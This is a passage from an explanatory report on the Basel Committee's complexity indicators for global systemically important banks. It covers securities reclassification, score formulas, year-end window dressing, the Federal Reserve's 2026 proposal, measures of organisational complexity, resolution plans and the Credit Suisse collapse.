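| Everything else, such as low-rated bonds and unlisted shares | No deduction | €100 |

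Banks report their holdings before subtracting any short positions (sales of borrowed securities that they must later return). A dealer that owns €5 billion of a company's shares and has sold €5 billion of the same shares short has no exposure to their price but still reports €5 billion. The indicator excludes loans, derivatives and most securities held by insurance subsidiaries.

Adding up a bank's holdings gives only a rough guide to fire-sale damage. In *Fire-Sale Spillovers and Systemic Risk* (2021), Duarte and Eisenbach built an index of US banks' vulnerability to fire sales. The index tripled between 2004 and 2008, mostly because banks were selling assets faster to restore their leverage and because illiquid assets were becoming more concentrated in the banks most likely to spread losses. The Committee's formula does not account for how indebted a bank is or how many others hold the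 same securities, so a bank gets the same score for €50 billion of bonds whether nobody else owns them or every large bank does.

### Moving bonds to held-to-maturity

Under US accounting rules, a bank that intends and is able to hold a bond until the borrower repays it can classify the bond as held-to-maturity and carry it at amortised cost. The bank can also move a bond into this category from available-for-sale. Any loss up to the date of the move stays in a separate line of the bank's equity and shrinks to zero over the bond's remaining life. Later price changes no longer affect equity. The Basel formula covers only securities at fair value, so the bond drops out of the indicator.

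How far the indicator falls depends on the bond. The bank in the example above reports €149 billion. If it moves €40 billion of bonds to held-to-maturity, the result is one of the following:

| Bonds moved, €40 billion | Calculation, € billion | New indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 150 + 210 − 160 − 51 | 149 |
| Bonds of US mortgage agencies | 150 + 210 − 200 − 17 | 143 |
| Bonds outside the liquid categories | 150 + 210 − 200 − 51 | 109 |

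In all three cases the bank still owns the same bonds, and they would be worth the same in a forced sale. But moving illiquid bonds reduces the indicator by more than a quarter, which lowers the bank's overall score by about six points at the end-2024 sample total. Moving government bonds changes neither, because the formula had already subtracted them.

US banks have moved very large amounts of securities to held-to-maturity. JPMorgan Chase transferred about $164 billion in 2020, $105 billion in 2021 and $78 billion in 2022, citing capital management. Most were Treasury bonds and federal agency mortgage bonds, which count for little or nothing in the Basel formula, so a lower surcharge is very unlikely to have been the main aim.

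Ordinary capital rules give banks a stronger motive than the G-SIB score does to move bonds to held-to-maturity. In 2013 US regulators decided that the largest banks' capital should reflect unrealised gains and losses on available-for-sale securities, which the rules had previously ignored. Under that change, a 10% fall in the price of €40 billion of agency mortgage bonds would reduce a bank's capital by €4 billion before tax. Moving those bonds to held-to-maturity prevents that reduction, but lowers the bank's G-SIB score by less than one point.

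In *Regulation and Risk Shuffling in Bank Securities Portfolios* (2018), Fuster and Vickery followed individual securities in US banks' portfolios through that change. They found little clear evidence that the affected banks had made their portfolios less risky. Instead, the banks reclassified securities, especially those most sensitive to interest rates. A bank that mainly wanted a lower surcharge would have reclassified its least liquid securities.

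Weak banks have a further reason to reclassify securities. *Bank Fragility and Reclassification of Securities into HTM* (Granja, 2023) found that banks with lower capital ratios and more uninsured deposits were more likely to move securities into the held-to-maturity (HTM) category in 2021 and 2022, as interest rates began to rise. *Bank Valuation and Accounting Discretion during a Financial Crisis* (Huizinga and Laeven, 2012) similarly found that distressed banks used the classification of mortgage-backed securities to make their books look better during the mortgage crisis.

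The incentive may soon spread to more banks. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the US regulators' 2026 proposals would require all banks in Categories I to IV, broadly those with more than $100 billion in assets, to include unrealised gains and losses on available-for-sale securities in their core capital.

At the end of 2022, US banks had about $620 billion of unrealised losses on securities, more than half of them in held-to-maturity portfolios. Silicon Valley Bank's held-to-maturity bonds were worth about $15 billion less than their book value, and its equity was about $16 billion. It failed in March 2023, two days after announcing a loss on the sale of other bonds. The US government or its mortgage agencies backed most of its bonds, so they would have added little to the Basel indicator in any accounting category. The formula's deductions reflect how easily a bank can sell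 a bond, and these bonds were easy to sell even though rising interest rates had reduced their value.

There is still an argument for leaving held-to-maturity securities out. A healthy bank that carries a bond at cost does not have to write it down when other sellers lower its price, so a fire sale has less effect on the bank's accounts. Ellul, Jotikasthira, Lundblad and Wang found in *Is Historical Cost Accounting a Panacea?* (2015) that during the financial crisis, US insurers that could carry more of their assets at cost were less likely to sell asset-backed securities after a downgrade. But to improve their capital, these insurers sold unrelated bonds on which they had gains, which passed the stress on to other markets.

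The argument is also weaker for the failing bank itself, because the authorities may have to sell its bonds whatever their category. The Basel Committee already collects the book value of held-to-maturity securities and says it may use the figure when it revises the indicators. Adding those securities, with the same deductions for liquid assets, would remove the advantage of reclassifying illiquid bonds. Banks would have to report which of these securities qualify as liquid, but most banks already need this information for the liquidity rules.

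### Who checks the classification

Both indicators depend on the bank's own judgement. For Level 3 assets, the bank decides how much an unobservable input matters, and the classification of a bond depends on what the bank intends to do with it. External auditors test the bank's valuation models, check whether it follows its written policy and look for evidence that it can hold its bonds to maturity. They do not make different banks adopt the same policy, so the bond in the first example could pass an audit at Level 3 in one bank and at Level 2 in another. Moving an asset between those levels changes neither profit nor equity, so auditors have less reason to dispute it. Audits can also miss large errors of judgement. For example, Deutsche Bank's auditor approved the 2008 accounts that the SEC later found misstated. An AI developer reporting how much of its model's behaviour it cannot explain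 would likewise be relying on its own judgement.

Accounting standards can change the figures. When banks outside the United States switched to IFRS 9, securities that they had classified as available-for-sale but held only to collect the payments moved to amortised cost and left the indicator. Other securities, which the old standard had kept at cost, were added because their payments did not consist only of principal and interest. US banks kept the older categories, so a US bank and a bank under IFRS 9 can report different amounts for identical bonds. The US bank can also change its figure more easily, because it can reclassify a bond when its intentions change. A bank under IFRS 9 can reclassify only when it changes how it manages a whole group of assets, which the standard expects to be rare.

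Some better data on Level 3 assets already exist. International standards require banks to publish how far their Level 3 values would change under other reasonable assumptions. An indicator based on the possible fall in value would count about €7 million for the private company's bond instead of €91.8 million, and far more for an asset whose value could be off by half. Banks also choose these ranges themselves, but supervisors could compare what several banks report for the same or similar assets, much as Cici, Gibson and Merrick did for mutual funds.

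## How the three indicators are scored and how banks respond

Every euro of the three indicator amounts adds to a bank's score, and banks respond to the resulting incentive to reduce those amounts. Classifying an asset or compressing a swap affects a bank's surcharge only by changing its score.

### From amounts to points

Each complexity indicator counts for one fifteenth of the overall score, because the three share a category worth one fifth. The table shows a hypothetical bank's scores, calculated against the Basel Committee's end-2024 totals, which the FSB used for its 2025 list. The securities figure is the amount left after the deduction for liquid assets.

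| Indicator | Bank's amount | Sample total | Bank's share | Points in the overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives notional | €40 trillion | €715.9 trillion | 5.6% | 37 |
| Level 3 assets | €20 billion | €756 billion | 2.6% | 18 |
| Trading and available-for-sale securities | €200 billion | €4,445 billion | 4.5% | 30 |
| All three | | | | 85 |

Complexity alone takes this bank almost two thirds of the way to the 130 points that lead to designation. The same formula, turned round, gives the price of a point:

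**amount worth one point = sample total × 15 ÷ 10,000**

One point corresponds to about €1.07 trillion of notional, €1.1 billion of Level 3 assets or €6.7 billion of securities. A euro of Level 3 assets therefore counts as much as €5.90 of securities or roughly €950 of notional. These rates follow from giving the three indicators equal weight and dividing by the sample banks' total holdings; the Committee did not choose them. At the end of 2017, when the sample held only €387 billion of Level 3 assets, a euro of them counted as much as €1,300 of notional.

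Adding €56 billion in total exposures, the size indicator, raises a bank's score by one point, as does buying €1.1 billion of hard-to-value loans for its trading book. This may partly explain why complexity contributed most to the score changes in the 2025 and 2026 lists. In both years the FSB attributed these mainly to changes in the banks' business, but a bank's score can also change when its business does not.

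### A share of a moving total

If the bank in the table had held the same amounts a year earlier, it would have scored 93 points on complexity instead of 85, because the sample totals were smaller then.

Much of that growth came from the dollar's rise against the euro during 2024. In euros, the notional total grew by 8% and the Level 3 total by 4%. In dollars, according to the Federal Reserve's *GSIB Framework Denominators*, notional grew by just over 1% and Level 3 assets fell by 2%. An American bank with $40 trillion, $20 billion and $200 billion on the three indicators in both years would have lost about two points, so the European bank gained a six-point advantage over it without doing anything.

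Currency moves can also raise scores. Peng Li, an analyst at the rating agency Fitch Bohua, said exchange rates had boosted the scores of Chinese banks in the 2025 exercise, according to Yicai Global's *China's ICBC Gets Global Systematically Important Bank Upgrade*. A year later the combined score of Chinese banks passed that of American banks for the first time. Mok (2026) attributed this to falling US scores for size and substitutability in *China overtakes US in aggregate bank systemic scores*. Those scores are shares, so they can fall even while the American banks are growing.

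Relative scoring has the advantage of never needing updates for inflation or economic growth, but it misses growth that all banks share. Between the end of 2001 and the end of 2007, the notional amount of OTC derivatives worldwide grew more than fivefold, according to Bank for International Settlements surveys. If every dealer had grown at the same pace, their relative scores would not have changed. That is acceptable for ranking banks, but the same score also determines how much extra capital they hold.

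### Fixed coefficients in the United States

An American G-SIB calculates two scores and must hold the larger of the two resulting surcharges. Method 1 is essentially the Basel formula. Method 2 replaces the substitutability category with a measure of short-term wholesale funding, such as overnight borrowing from other financial firms, which can disappear quickly in a crisis. Method 2 also multiplies the bank's amounts in the other categories by coefficients that the Federal Reserve fixed in 2015, so that a bank's score would depend on its own figures, not its competitors'.

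The coefficients for complexity are 0.155% for notional, 161.177% for Level 3 assets and 30.169% for securities, applied to amounts in billions of dollars:

**points = 0.00155 × notional + 1.61177 × Level 3 assets + 0.30169 × securities**

For a bank with $40 trillion of notional, $20 billion of Level 3 assets and $200 billion of securities, method 2 gives 62 + 32 + 60, or about 155 points. Method 1 gives the same bank 82. Most of the difference comes from a doubling that the Federal Reserve built into the method 2 coefficients. Under method 2, each additional $645 billion of notional, $620 million of Level 3 assets or $3.3 billion of securities adds one point.

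The weakness of a fixed coefficient is that a bank's score rises even when the bank only grows in line with the economy. Suppose prices and output together grow by 5% a year, and all banks grow with them. After ten years the bank's amounts are 63% larger. Its method 1 score is unchanged, but its complexity points under method 2 have risen from 155 to 252. That increase is nearly the width of a band, and each band is worth half a percentage point of surcharge.

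Total scores have followed a similar pattern. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, the combined method 2 scores of the eight American G-SIBs rose by 18%, while their method 1 scores fell by 3%. Six of the eight now face higher surcharges under US rules than under the Basel formula, and the gap is the widest on record (Walker 2026, *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*).

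The complexity indicators, however, contributed little to the drift. The Federal Reserve derived the coefficients from average sample totals for 2012 and 2013, so reversing the calculation recovers those totals, which can then be compared with the totals for the end of 2024.

| Indicator | Total implied by the coefficient | Actual total, end of 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives notional | $860 trillion | $744 trillion | −14% |
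| Level 3 assets | $827 billion | $786 billion | −5% |
| Trading and available-for-sale securities | $4.42 trillion | $4.62 trillion | +4% |
| Total exposures (size) | $90 trillion | $116 trillion | +28% |

Size is now far above the level at which the Federal Reserve set the size coefficient. Notional amounts and Level 3 assets, measured in dollars, are still below the levels used to set their coefficients. This difference matters for the reform the Federal Reserve proposed in 2026.

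### Lower for one day

The Basel score uses year-end figures, which most banks report as of 31 December, Canadian banks as of the end of October, and Japanese and Indian banks as of the end of March. A bank can benefit greatly from having a low figure on its reporting date.

A bank with €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets and a score of 331 would drop a bucket if it cut its score to 329, and would then need €5 billion less equity. If equity costs the bank five percentage points a year more than borrowing does, it would save €250 million a year. To lose the two points, it must shed about €2.1 trillion of derivatives notional, €2.3 billion of Level 3 assets or €13 billion of securities. Level 3 assets are hard to sell quickly, for the same reasons that they are classified as Level 3. Securities are easier to sell, and even if selling €13 billion of them in December and buying them back in January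 cost 0.5%, the bank would pay about €67 million. Compressing swaps is even cheaper, since the bank gives up no business.

The timing of the surcharge also helps banks. Under the rules the FSB describes, a bank that moves up a bucket has about fourteen months before it needs the extra capital. If a bank moves down, its requirement falls immediately unless its national authority delays the change.

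Relative scoring under method 1 weakens the incentive to cut in one respect, because a bank lowers its score only by cutting proportionally more than the others do. If every bank in the sample cut its notional by a tenth, no bank's share or score would change. Under method 2, a bank's cut lowers its score by the same amount whatever its competitors do.

### The evidence on window dressing

A fall in reported figures at year-end proves little without a comparison, because trading slows in December anyway. In *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges*, a 2020 Federal Reserve note, Jared Berry, Akber Khan and Marcelo Rezende compared American G-SIBs with other large American banks, which face no surcharge. The G-SIBs cut their derivatives notional by more at year-end. Some of that gap could reflect the G-SIBs' line of business rather than the surcharge,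 because they include the biggest derivatives dealers, which have far more offsetting swaps to compress.

In *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (2022), Markus Behn, Giacomo Mangiante, Laura Parisi and Michael Wedow found that systemically important banks reduced a range of activities at year-end. The reductions were larger at banks that had more to gain from a lower score and at those whose balance sheets were easier to adjust. This is some evidence that the reductions are more than an ordinary December lull, which would not obviously produce this pattern. Luis Garcia, Ulf Lewrick and Taja Sečnik also found lower year-end figures in *Is Window Dressing by Banks Systemically Important* (2021), a working paper of the Bank for International Settlements, and examined what they mean for designation.

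The fourth study, *Banks' Window-Dressing of the G-SIB Framework* (March 2024), by Matthew Naylor, Renzo Corrias and a co-author, came from inside the Basel process. It uses a quantitative impact study, in which the Basel Committee collects figures directly from banks to estimate the effect of a possible rule. The Federal Reserve cites it for the point that year-end cutbacks by large banks can harm others by draining liquidity from some markets. For example, a fund that relies on a dealer for overnight loans may find the dealer reluctant to have the loan on its books in the last days of December.

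The Federal Reserve has observed that American banks' method 2 scores tend to cluster just below the upper limit of a band, especially at year-end. This is the most telling sign that banks aim for a particular score, because a seasonal slowdown would lower scores but would not make them stop just short of a threshold.

The Federal Reserve also estimated that using averages over the year, instead of values on a single date, would raise method 1 scores by 2% to 3% and method 2 scores by about 2%, on average across the eight banks. Most of the increase comes from the complexity category, especially derivatives notional. A 2% increase adds about ten points, or a tenth of a band, to a method 2 score of 500. Window dressing on this scale rarely makes much difference unless a bank is close to a threshold.

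The estimate could also be too low or too high. It relies on quarterly data from 2017 to 2024, so it misses changes within a quarter. If a bank also trims its figures at the end of March, June and September, the quarterly average is too low and the estimate understates the problem. But if banks everywhere moved to averages, the sample totals would rise too, cancelling part of the increase in method 1 scores.

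### What averaging changes

The Basel Committee consulted in March 2024 on using averages in the international score, before its final amendments of October 2026. How well averaging works depends on how often the bank has to measure its notional. Suppose a bank has €44 trillion of notional all year except in the last five business days of December, when it compresses this to €40 trillion. The table shows its points on the notional indicator, assuming the sample total doesn't change.

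| Measurement | Notional counted | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Last day of the year | €40.0 trillion | 37.2 |
| Average of four quarter-ends | €43.0 trillion | 40.0 |
| Average of twelve month-ends | €43.7 trillion | 40.7 |
| Daily average | €43.9 trillion | 40.9 |

Any average removes most of the benefit of a single dip, but the bank can adapt. If it compresses just before each quarter-end, the quarterly average goes back to €40 trillion, and compressing before each month-end does the same to the monthly average. With daily averages, the bank has to keep its notional low for most of the year to get a lower score, and it then really does have fewer contracts to unwind.

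### The Federal Reserve's 2026 proposal

In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed changing both the measurement and the coefficients, but it had not adopted the rule by the beginning of December. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a vote on the separate Basel capital rules by the end of the year, according to Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026), a Reuters report. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reported from the same testimony that the surcharge rule should follow the same timetable, with no specific date.

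Under the proposal, G-SIBs would report derivatives notional and securities as averages of daily values, and Level 3 assets as averages of monthly values. The Federal Reserve reasons that banks can easily adjust notional and securities around a reporting date and already track them daily for other purposes. Level 3 assets are hard to trade, so daily figures would add cost and little accuracy. The Fed does not expect banks to revalue Level 3 assets every month, so a bank could average the same stale estimate several times. Monthly averages would reveal that a bank had sold or reclassified assets in December, but not that its valuations were out of date.

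Large banks that are not G-SIBs would only have to average four quarterly values, because the Federal Reserve thinks they have less reason to manage their figures. That is true of most of them, but not of a bank just under 130 points, because designation would bring a surcharge of at least 1% and the other obligations of a G-SIB.

The second part of the proposal would divide the method 2 coefficients for size, interconnectedness, complexity and cross-jurisdictional activity by 1.2, to offset the gap of about 20 percentage points that opened between the two scores after 2019. The hypothetical bank's 155 complexity points would become 129. The Federal Reserve would then lower the coefficients each year in line with the three-year average growth of US gross domestic product (GDP), before adjustment for inflation. A bank that grew as fast as the economy would keep the same score. In 2015 the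 Board had worried that automatic indexing would raise scores, and therefore capital requirements, in a recession. The new version would avoid this by leaving the coefficients unchanged when average growth is negative.

A third change would replace bands of 100 points, each worth half a percentage point of surcharge, with bands of 20 points, each worth a tenth. At present a method 2 score of 529 leads to a surcharge of 2.5% and a score of 530 to one of 3.0%. Under the proposal the surcharges would be 2.7% and 2.8%. A bank just above a threshold would therefore gain much less from a small cut in its score, while a bank in the middle of a wide band, which now gains nothing from losing ten points, would often gain a little. The new bands would spread the incentive to cut scores more evenly among banks without reducing it overall, so the proposal relies on averaging to stop banks from lowering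 their scores for a single day.

The Federal Reserve compared its plan with three other ways to adjust the coefficients. All four options include the same change to the short-term funding measure. That change accounts for about half of the fall in scores under the proposal.

| Option | Adjustment to the coefficients | Fall in the eight banks' combined method 2 scores |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal | Divide by 1.2, then index to GDP | 22% |
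| Inflation indexing | Adjust for the 34% rise in consumer prices since 2015 | 30% |
| Global denominators | Recalculate from the latest two years of sample totals | 17% |
| Reference bank | Cut by 40% | 33% |

### Objections

Banks disagree mainly about funding. The Federal Reserve wants to measure short-term funding in dollars instead of as a proportion of risk-weighted assets, which would help banks with few risk-weighted assets and hurt those with many. Volkova (2026) reported in *Clash of titans* that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America raised concerns about the change, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported it. The industry is more united on complexity, behind the trade associations' request for month-end averages of notional. Month-end figures would be simpler to produce but would let banks time their compression to twelve known dates.

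A stronger objection, from the opposite side, is that the proposal is too generous on complexity. The Federal Reserve would apply the same factor of 1.2, which reflects the drift in total scores, to categories that drifted by very different amounts. The cut would bring the size coefficient roughly into line with today's total, but it would push the complexity coefficients further from theirs. After the cut, the notional coefficient would fit a sample total of about $1,030 trillion, when the actual total is $744 trillion. The Level 3 coefficient would fit a total of about $990 billion, when the actual total is $786 billion.

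The Federal Reserve could reply that the cut looks reasonable if growth is measured from the end of 2019. Since then, the notional total has grown by 19% in dollars, the securities total by 20% and the Level 3 total by 36%. But the coefficients date from 2012 and 2013, and the notional total shrank a great deal before it recovered. Recalculating each coefficient from recent totals, as in the global denominators option, would reflect the change in each category separately. It would raise the notional coefficient to about 0.18% and leave the securities coefficient almost unchanged.

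Indexing to GDP creates a similar problem over a longer period. US GDP grew by more than 70% in dollars between 2013 and 2024, while the sample's notional shrank. If the Federal Reserve had indexed the coefficients from the start, a bank with a constant share of the world's derivatives would have lost about half its notional points by the end of 2024. That is the right result if the score is meant to measure harm relative to the size of the economy, but the case for indexing is weaker if it is meant to measure how much work a failed bank leaves behind, because a larger economy does not make contracts quicker to close out.

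## Whether the indicators show how hard a bank is to resolve

The three complexity indicators describe what a bank holds, not how it is organised. Organisation matters for resolution because an authority that takes over a failed bank has to deal with its legal entities, the separately incorporated companies that make up the group. Each has its own creditors, and many are subject to a different country's courts and regulators. *The Corporate Complexity of Global Systemically Important Banks* (Carmassi and Herring, 2016) reports that BNP Paribas had 2,460 majority-owned subsidiaries at the end of 2013, while ICBC had 56.

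### Counting companies

Carmassi and Herring used a commercial database to count the companies that each of 29 G-SIBs controlled through an unbroken chain of majority ownership. The average per bank rose from 500 in 2002 to about 1,000 in 2013. Takeovers explain much of the growth, because they add companies that take money and management time to merge or close. According to Federal Reserve data, JPMorgan Chase had 1,569 subsidiaries at the end of 2003 and 3,406 a year later, after it bought Bank One.

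In 2013, the number of subsidiaries had a correlation of 0.50 with the official complexity score, so differences in the score account for only about a quarter of the differences in subsidiary counts. The number of subsidiaries had a correlation of 0.55 with derivatives notional, 0.40 with trading and available-for-sale securities, and 0.38 with Level 3 assets. These three official indicators correlated more closely with one another, at 0.68 to 0.76. A subsidiary count would therefore add more new information than another balance-sheet figure of the same kind.

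When the Federal Reserve adopted its own scoring rule in 2015, it left out organisational complexity, arguing that Level 3 assets and cross-jurisdictional activity already reflected it indirectly. Yet of the three complexity indicators, Level 3 assets have the weakest connection with the number of subsidiaries.

A simple count of subsidiaries also has serious faults. Many subsidiaries are shells or vehicles for a single transaction. Citigroup had 1,945 subsidiaries in mid-2014, but the database showed only 31 with more than $10 billion of assets. The count also misses foreign branches. These are legally part of the parent bank, but a host country might seize them in a crisis and treat them as separate companies.

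Sources disagree on how many subsidiaries a bank has. Carmassi and Herring counted 356 at Goldman Sachs at the end of 2013, while the Federal Reserve listed 14,814. The Federal Reserve generally used 25% ownership as its test of control, and it added other companies of interest to it, probably including those in which Goldman holds large stakes as an investor. Goldman had less than a third as many subsidiaries as JPMorgan by Carmassi and Herring's count, but more than three times as many by the Federal Reserve's.

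### Spread across industries and countries

Where a bank's companies are matters as well as how many it has. Cetorelli and Goldberg (2014), in *Measures of Global Bank Complexity*, therefore measured how evenly a bank's companies are spread across types of business and regions of the world. For a bank whose companies fall into *T* groups, the formula is

**dispersion = *T* ÷ (*T* − 1) × (1 − sum of the squared shares of each group)**

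The result is 0 if all the companies are in one group and 1 if they are divided equally among all the groups.

Goldberg and Meehl (2020), in *Complexity in Large U.S. Banks*, applied similar measures to the 50 largest American banking groups, setting *T* to the number of countries in which a bank has companies. This choice can make the score misleading. A bank with one company in France and one in Belgium gets the maximum score of 1, while a bank with 800 companies at home and five in each of forty other countries scores 0.37, although its failure would involve forty-one legal systems.

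The two studies and Carmassi and Herring's allow a comparison with size:

| Measure | Banks | Correlation with total assets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of companies (both in logarithms) | 29 G-SIBs, 2002–2013 | 0.44 |
| Number of companies | 50 largest US banks, 2017 | 0.76 |
| Number of industries | 50 largest US banks, 2017 | 0.81 |
| Number of countries | 50 largest US banks, 2017 | 0.84 |
| Dispersion across countries | 50 largest US banks, 2017 | 0.44 |
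| Dispersion across types of business | 50 largest US banks, 2017 | −0.22 |

Counts of industries and countries track bank size so closely that adding them to the score would largely count size twice. The dispersion measures depend less on size. Cetorelli and Goldberg found the same pattern in their sample of 170 banking groups, where size explained 79% of the variation in company counts among American banks and 48% among foreign ones, but at most 23% of the variation in geographical dispersion and 3% in business dispersion.

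Banks can also grow while their number of companies falls. Between 2007 and 2017 the average assets of the 50 largest American banks rose from $178 billion to $252 billion, while their average number of companies fell from 232 to 189 and the largest number in any one bank fell from 2,834 to 1,258. *Complexity and Riskiness of Banking Organizations* (Buch and Goldberg, 2021), which draws on research by central banks in more than a dozen countries, concludes that size is not a sufficient proxy for complexity, because banks of similar size organise themselves very differently.

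### The shape of the ownership tree

Counts and dispersion ignore who owns whom, which decides how many authorities have to cooperate. Suppose company A owns B and C, and C owns D and E. Two companies are French and three are British, but they can be arranged in different ways:

| Company | Owner | Country in bank 1 | Country in bank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | France | France |
| B | A | France | Britain |
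| C | A | Britain | France |
| D | C | Britain | Britain |
| E | C | Britain | Britain |

Both banks have five companies in two countries and a dispersion of 0.96. In bank 1, the British authorities can take control of C and reach D and E through it. In bank 2, three separate British companies each have a French owner, so the British authorities have to deal with the French authorities over each of the three.

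*The intrafirm complexity of systemically important financial institutions* (Lumsdaine, Rockmore and colleagues, 2021) measures this difference by the share of subsidiaries that are in the same country as their immediate owner. In bank 1 the share is three out of four, or 0.75, because only C has a foreign owner. In bank 2 it is 0.25, because only C has an owner from its own country. A related method, grouping connected companies from the same country, gives two groups in bank 1 and four in bank 2. The same calculations work for industries, which matter where different regulators supervise banks, insurers and securities firms.

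*The Complexity of Bank Holding Companies* (Flood, Kenett and colleagues, 2020) used American regulatory filings to measure the ownership trees of bank holding companies. These measures were highly correlated with the official complexity indicators but less correlated with size than those indicators were. This is the best evidence that the official indicators reflect something about how a bank is organised, though it also suggests that they partly measure size.

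Tree measures need complete and consistent ownership data, and small changes in reporting can affect them. Lumsdaine and colleagues studied 29 large banks and insurers in 2011 and 2013. None had an ownership tree more than seven levels deep in 2011, but eleven did in 2013. American rules on which subsidiaries to report changed between those years, so some of the extra levels may already have existed in 2011.

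### What resolution plans test

Authorities can ask a bank to show how it could be wound down, instead of relying on a proxy. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the largest banks to file resolution plans, or living wills. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and handles failed banks, review the plans together.

Most of the eight American G-SIBs plan for the parent company alone to enter bankruptcy while its subsidiaries stay open. The agencies check whether the parent could get enough capital and cash to the subsidiaries in time, and whether all the subsidiaries would keep their access to payments, computer systems and staff. They also examine how the bank would wind down its derivatives and whether its legal structure would let a buyer take over one business without the rest. The agencies call a weakness that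 raises doubts about the plan a "shortcoming" and one that could make the plan unworkable a "deficiency". A bank that fails to correct a deficiency faces tighter capital rules, limits on growth and eventually forced sales of businesses.

In 2014 the agencies rejected the resolution plans of eleven large banks and demanded simpler legal structures. Their April 2016 decisions on the next round of plans can be compared with Carmassi and Herring's company counts.

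| Bank | Majority-owned subsidiaries, end of 2013 | Agencies' verdict, April 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | 1,997 | Shortcomings only |
| Bank of America | 1,891 | Deficient |
| Wells Fargo | 1,570 | Deficient |
| JPMorgan Chase | 1,246 | Deficient |
| Morgan Stanley | 1,194 | Agencies disagreed |
| Goldman Sachs | 356 | Agencies disagreed |
| Bank of New York Mellon | 238 | Deficient |
| State Street | 167 | Deficient |

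Neither subsidiary counts nor the official indicators would have predicted these results. Citigroup had the most subsidiaries and one of the largest derivatives books, yet it did best. State Street had few subsidiaries and few hard-to-value assets, but its plan was deficient. One reason is that the agencies judged preparation as well as complexity, and a complex bank can be well prepared.

Wells Fargo provides the strongest evidence for an organisational measure. It had far fewer derivatives than JPMorgan but more subsidiaries, and in December 2016 the agencies ruled that it had still not fixed its deficiencies in legal structure and shared services. They barred it from setting up new international banking entities or buying non-bank subsidiaries until it fixed them, which it did the following spring.

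In other cases, the notional indicator was high for banks that did have resolution problems. In 2024 the agencies found weaknesses in how Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, four of the world's largest dealers, planned to unwind their derivatives. Bloomberg Law's *Fed Finds No Shortcomings in Wall Street Banks’ Living Wills* (2026) reported that the agencies found no shortcomings in the next plans, in which the four banks had addressed those weaknesses.

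According to the FDIC's *Agencies Publish Resolution Plan Feedback Letters* (2026), that round covered the eight American G-SIBs and 56 foreign banks, and the agencies found no shortcomings or deficiencies in any of the plans. Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency and an FDIC board member, abstained from the vote to release the letters because he sees problems in the planning process, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish 'living will' feedback* (2026). The law firm Moore & Van Allen noted in *A lighter supervisory touch but not a lower bar* that the agencies no longer told the eight banks how to refine their capabilities and left the banks to examine those capabilities themselves.

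A review that all 64 banks pass cannot rank them, so it could not replace the score. But reviews have an effect the score lacks, because they identify what a bank should fix. Correa and Goldberg (2020) found in *Bank Complexity, Governance, and Risk* that American rules aimed at organisational complexity had reduced it significantly. The banks then added less to risk across the financial system but became more exposed to shortages of cash, possibly because a group with fewer affiliates has fewer places to raise money.

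### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse was in the lowest G-SIB bucket when it collapsed in March 2023. The G-SIB score is not designed to predict failure, but the rescue shows what made the bank hard to resolve.

After years of losses and scandals, clients withdrew money from Credit Suisse, and its deposits fell by 138 billion Swiss francs in the last quarter of 2022. A second run began in mid-March 2023. On 19 March the Swiss government announced that UBS would buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs. The Swiss National Bank offered up to 200 billion francs in further loans, half of them guaranteed by the government. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, ordered Credit Suisse to write off about 16 billion francs of its riskiest bonds.

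The complexity indicators would have captured one major obstacle, the assets that were hard to value. UBS had a weekend to examine Credit Suisse and would not take on all of it without protection against losses. The government agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses, after the first 5 billion, on a portfolio of about 44 billion francs made up mainly of derivatives, loans and structured products. Credit Suisse had reported equity of about 45 billion francs at the end of 2022, fifteen times the purchase price. Doubts about valuations do not explain all of that discount, since UBS was the only bidder and also expected lawsuits and heavy restructuring costs.

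The indicators would have missed these other obstacles:

- **The speed of the run.** Nothing in the complexity category measures how quickly clients can leave.
- **A gap in Swiss law.** Switzerland had no standing arrangement for government-guaranteed central bank loans to a large bank in resolution, and the government had to create one by emergency decree.
- **Bonds held abroad.** The alternative to a sale was to convert Credit Suisse's bonds into shares. The FSB's review later in 2023 concluded that this had been an executable option, but it also found unresolved questions about how such a conversion would comply with American securities law.
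- **Capital in the wrong place.** FINMA had let the parent bank use a lenient valuation of its subsidiaries in calculating its capital. The parent was therefore weaker than the group's consolidated figures suggested.

Organisational measures would have shown little of this either. Credit Suisse had 340 majority-owned subsidiaries at the end of 2013, less than half the median for G-SIBs, and ranked 21st of the 29. A tree measure would have shown its foreign subsidiaries but not the value its parent put on them. Yet UBS, a willing buyer with government support, took more than fourteen months to merge the two parent banks.

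### Why the score ignores resolution regimes

Supervisors could not have taken the gap in Swiss law into account even if they had noticed it, because the Basel Committee excludes the quality of resolution regimes from the score. The Committee gives no reason for this principle, but other principles in the same rules suggest several.

The most important reason to keep opinions of a country's resolution law out of its banks' scores is probably that supervisors judge their own country's banks. A government that has just passed a new resolution law will tend to think well of it, and if that opinion could lower a score, every country could argue for lower surcharges on its banks. Any adjustment must also rest on documented evidence, and no regime for winding down a G-SIB had any record to verify when the Committee wrote the principle. Finally, a weak regime calls for better laws, which separate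 work led by the FSB addresses, and extra capital is a poor substitute for them.

Leaving out the resolution regime has a real drawback, though, because the harm a failure does depends heavily on what the authorities can do. The Committee instead measures the harm a bank might do in an average country. Two identical banks receive identical scores even if only one of them could borrow from its central bank during resolution.

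The Committee has also departed from the principle once, in 2022, when it agreed that supervisors could treat exposures between countries in the European Banking Union as domestic when assigning banks based there to a bucket. The Union differs from other groups of countries mainly because its members share a supervisor and a resolution authority. Treating cross-border business there as less risky therefore amounts to a judgment about how good that arrangement is.

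### The case for the present indicators

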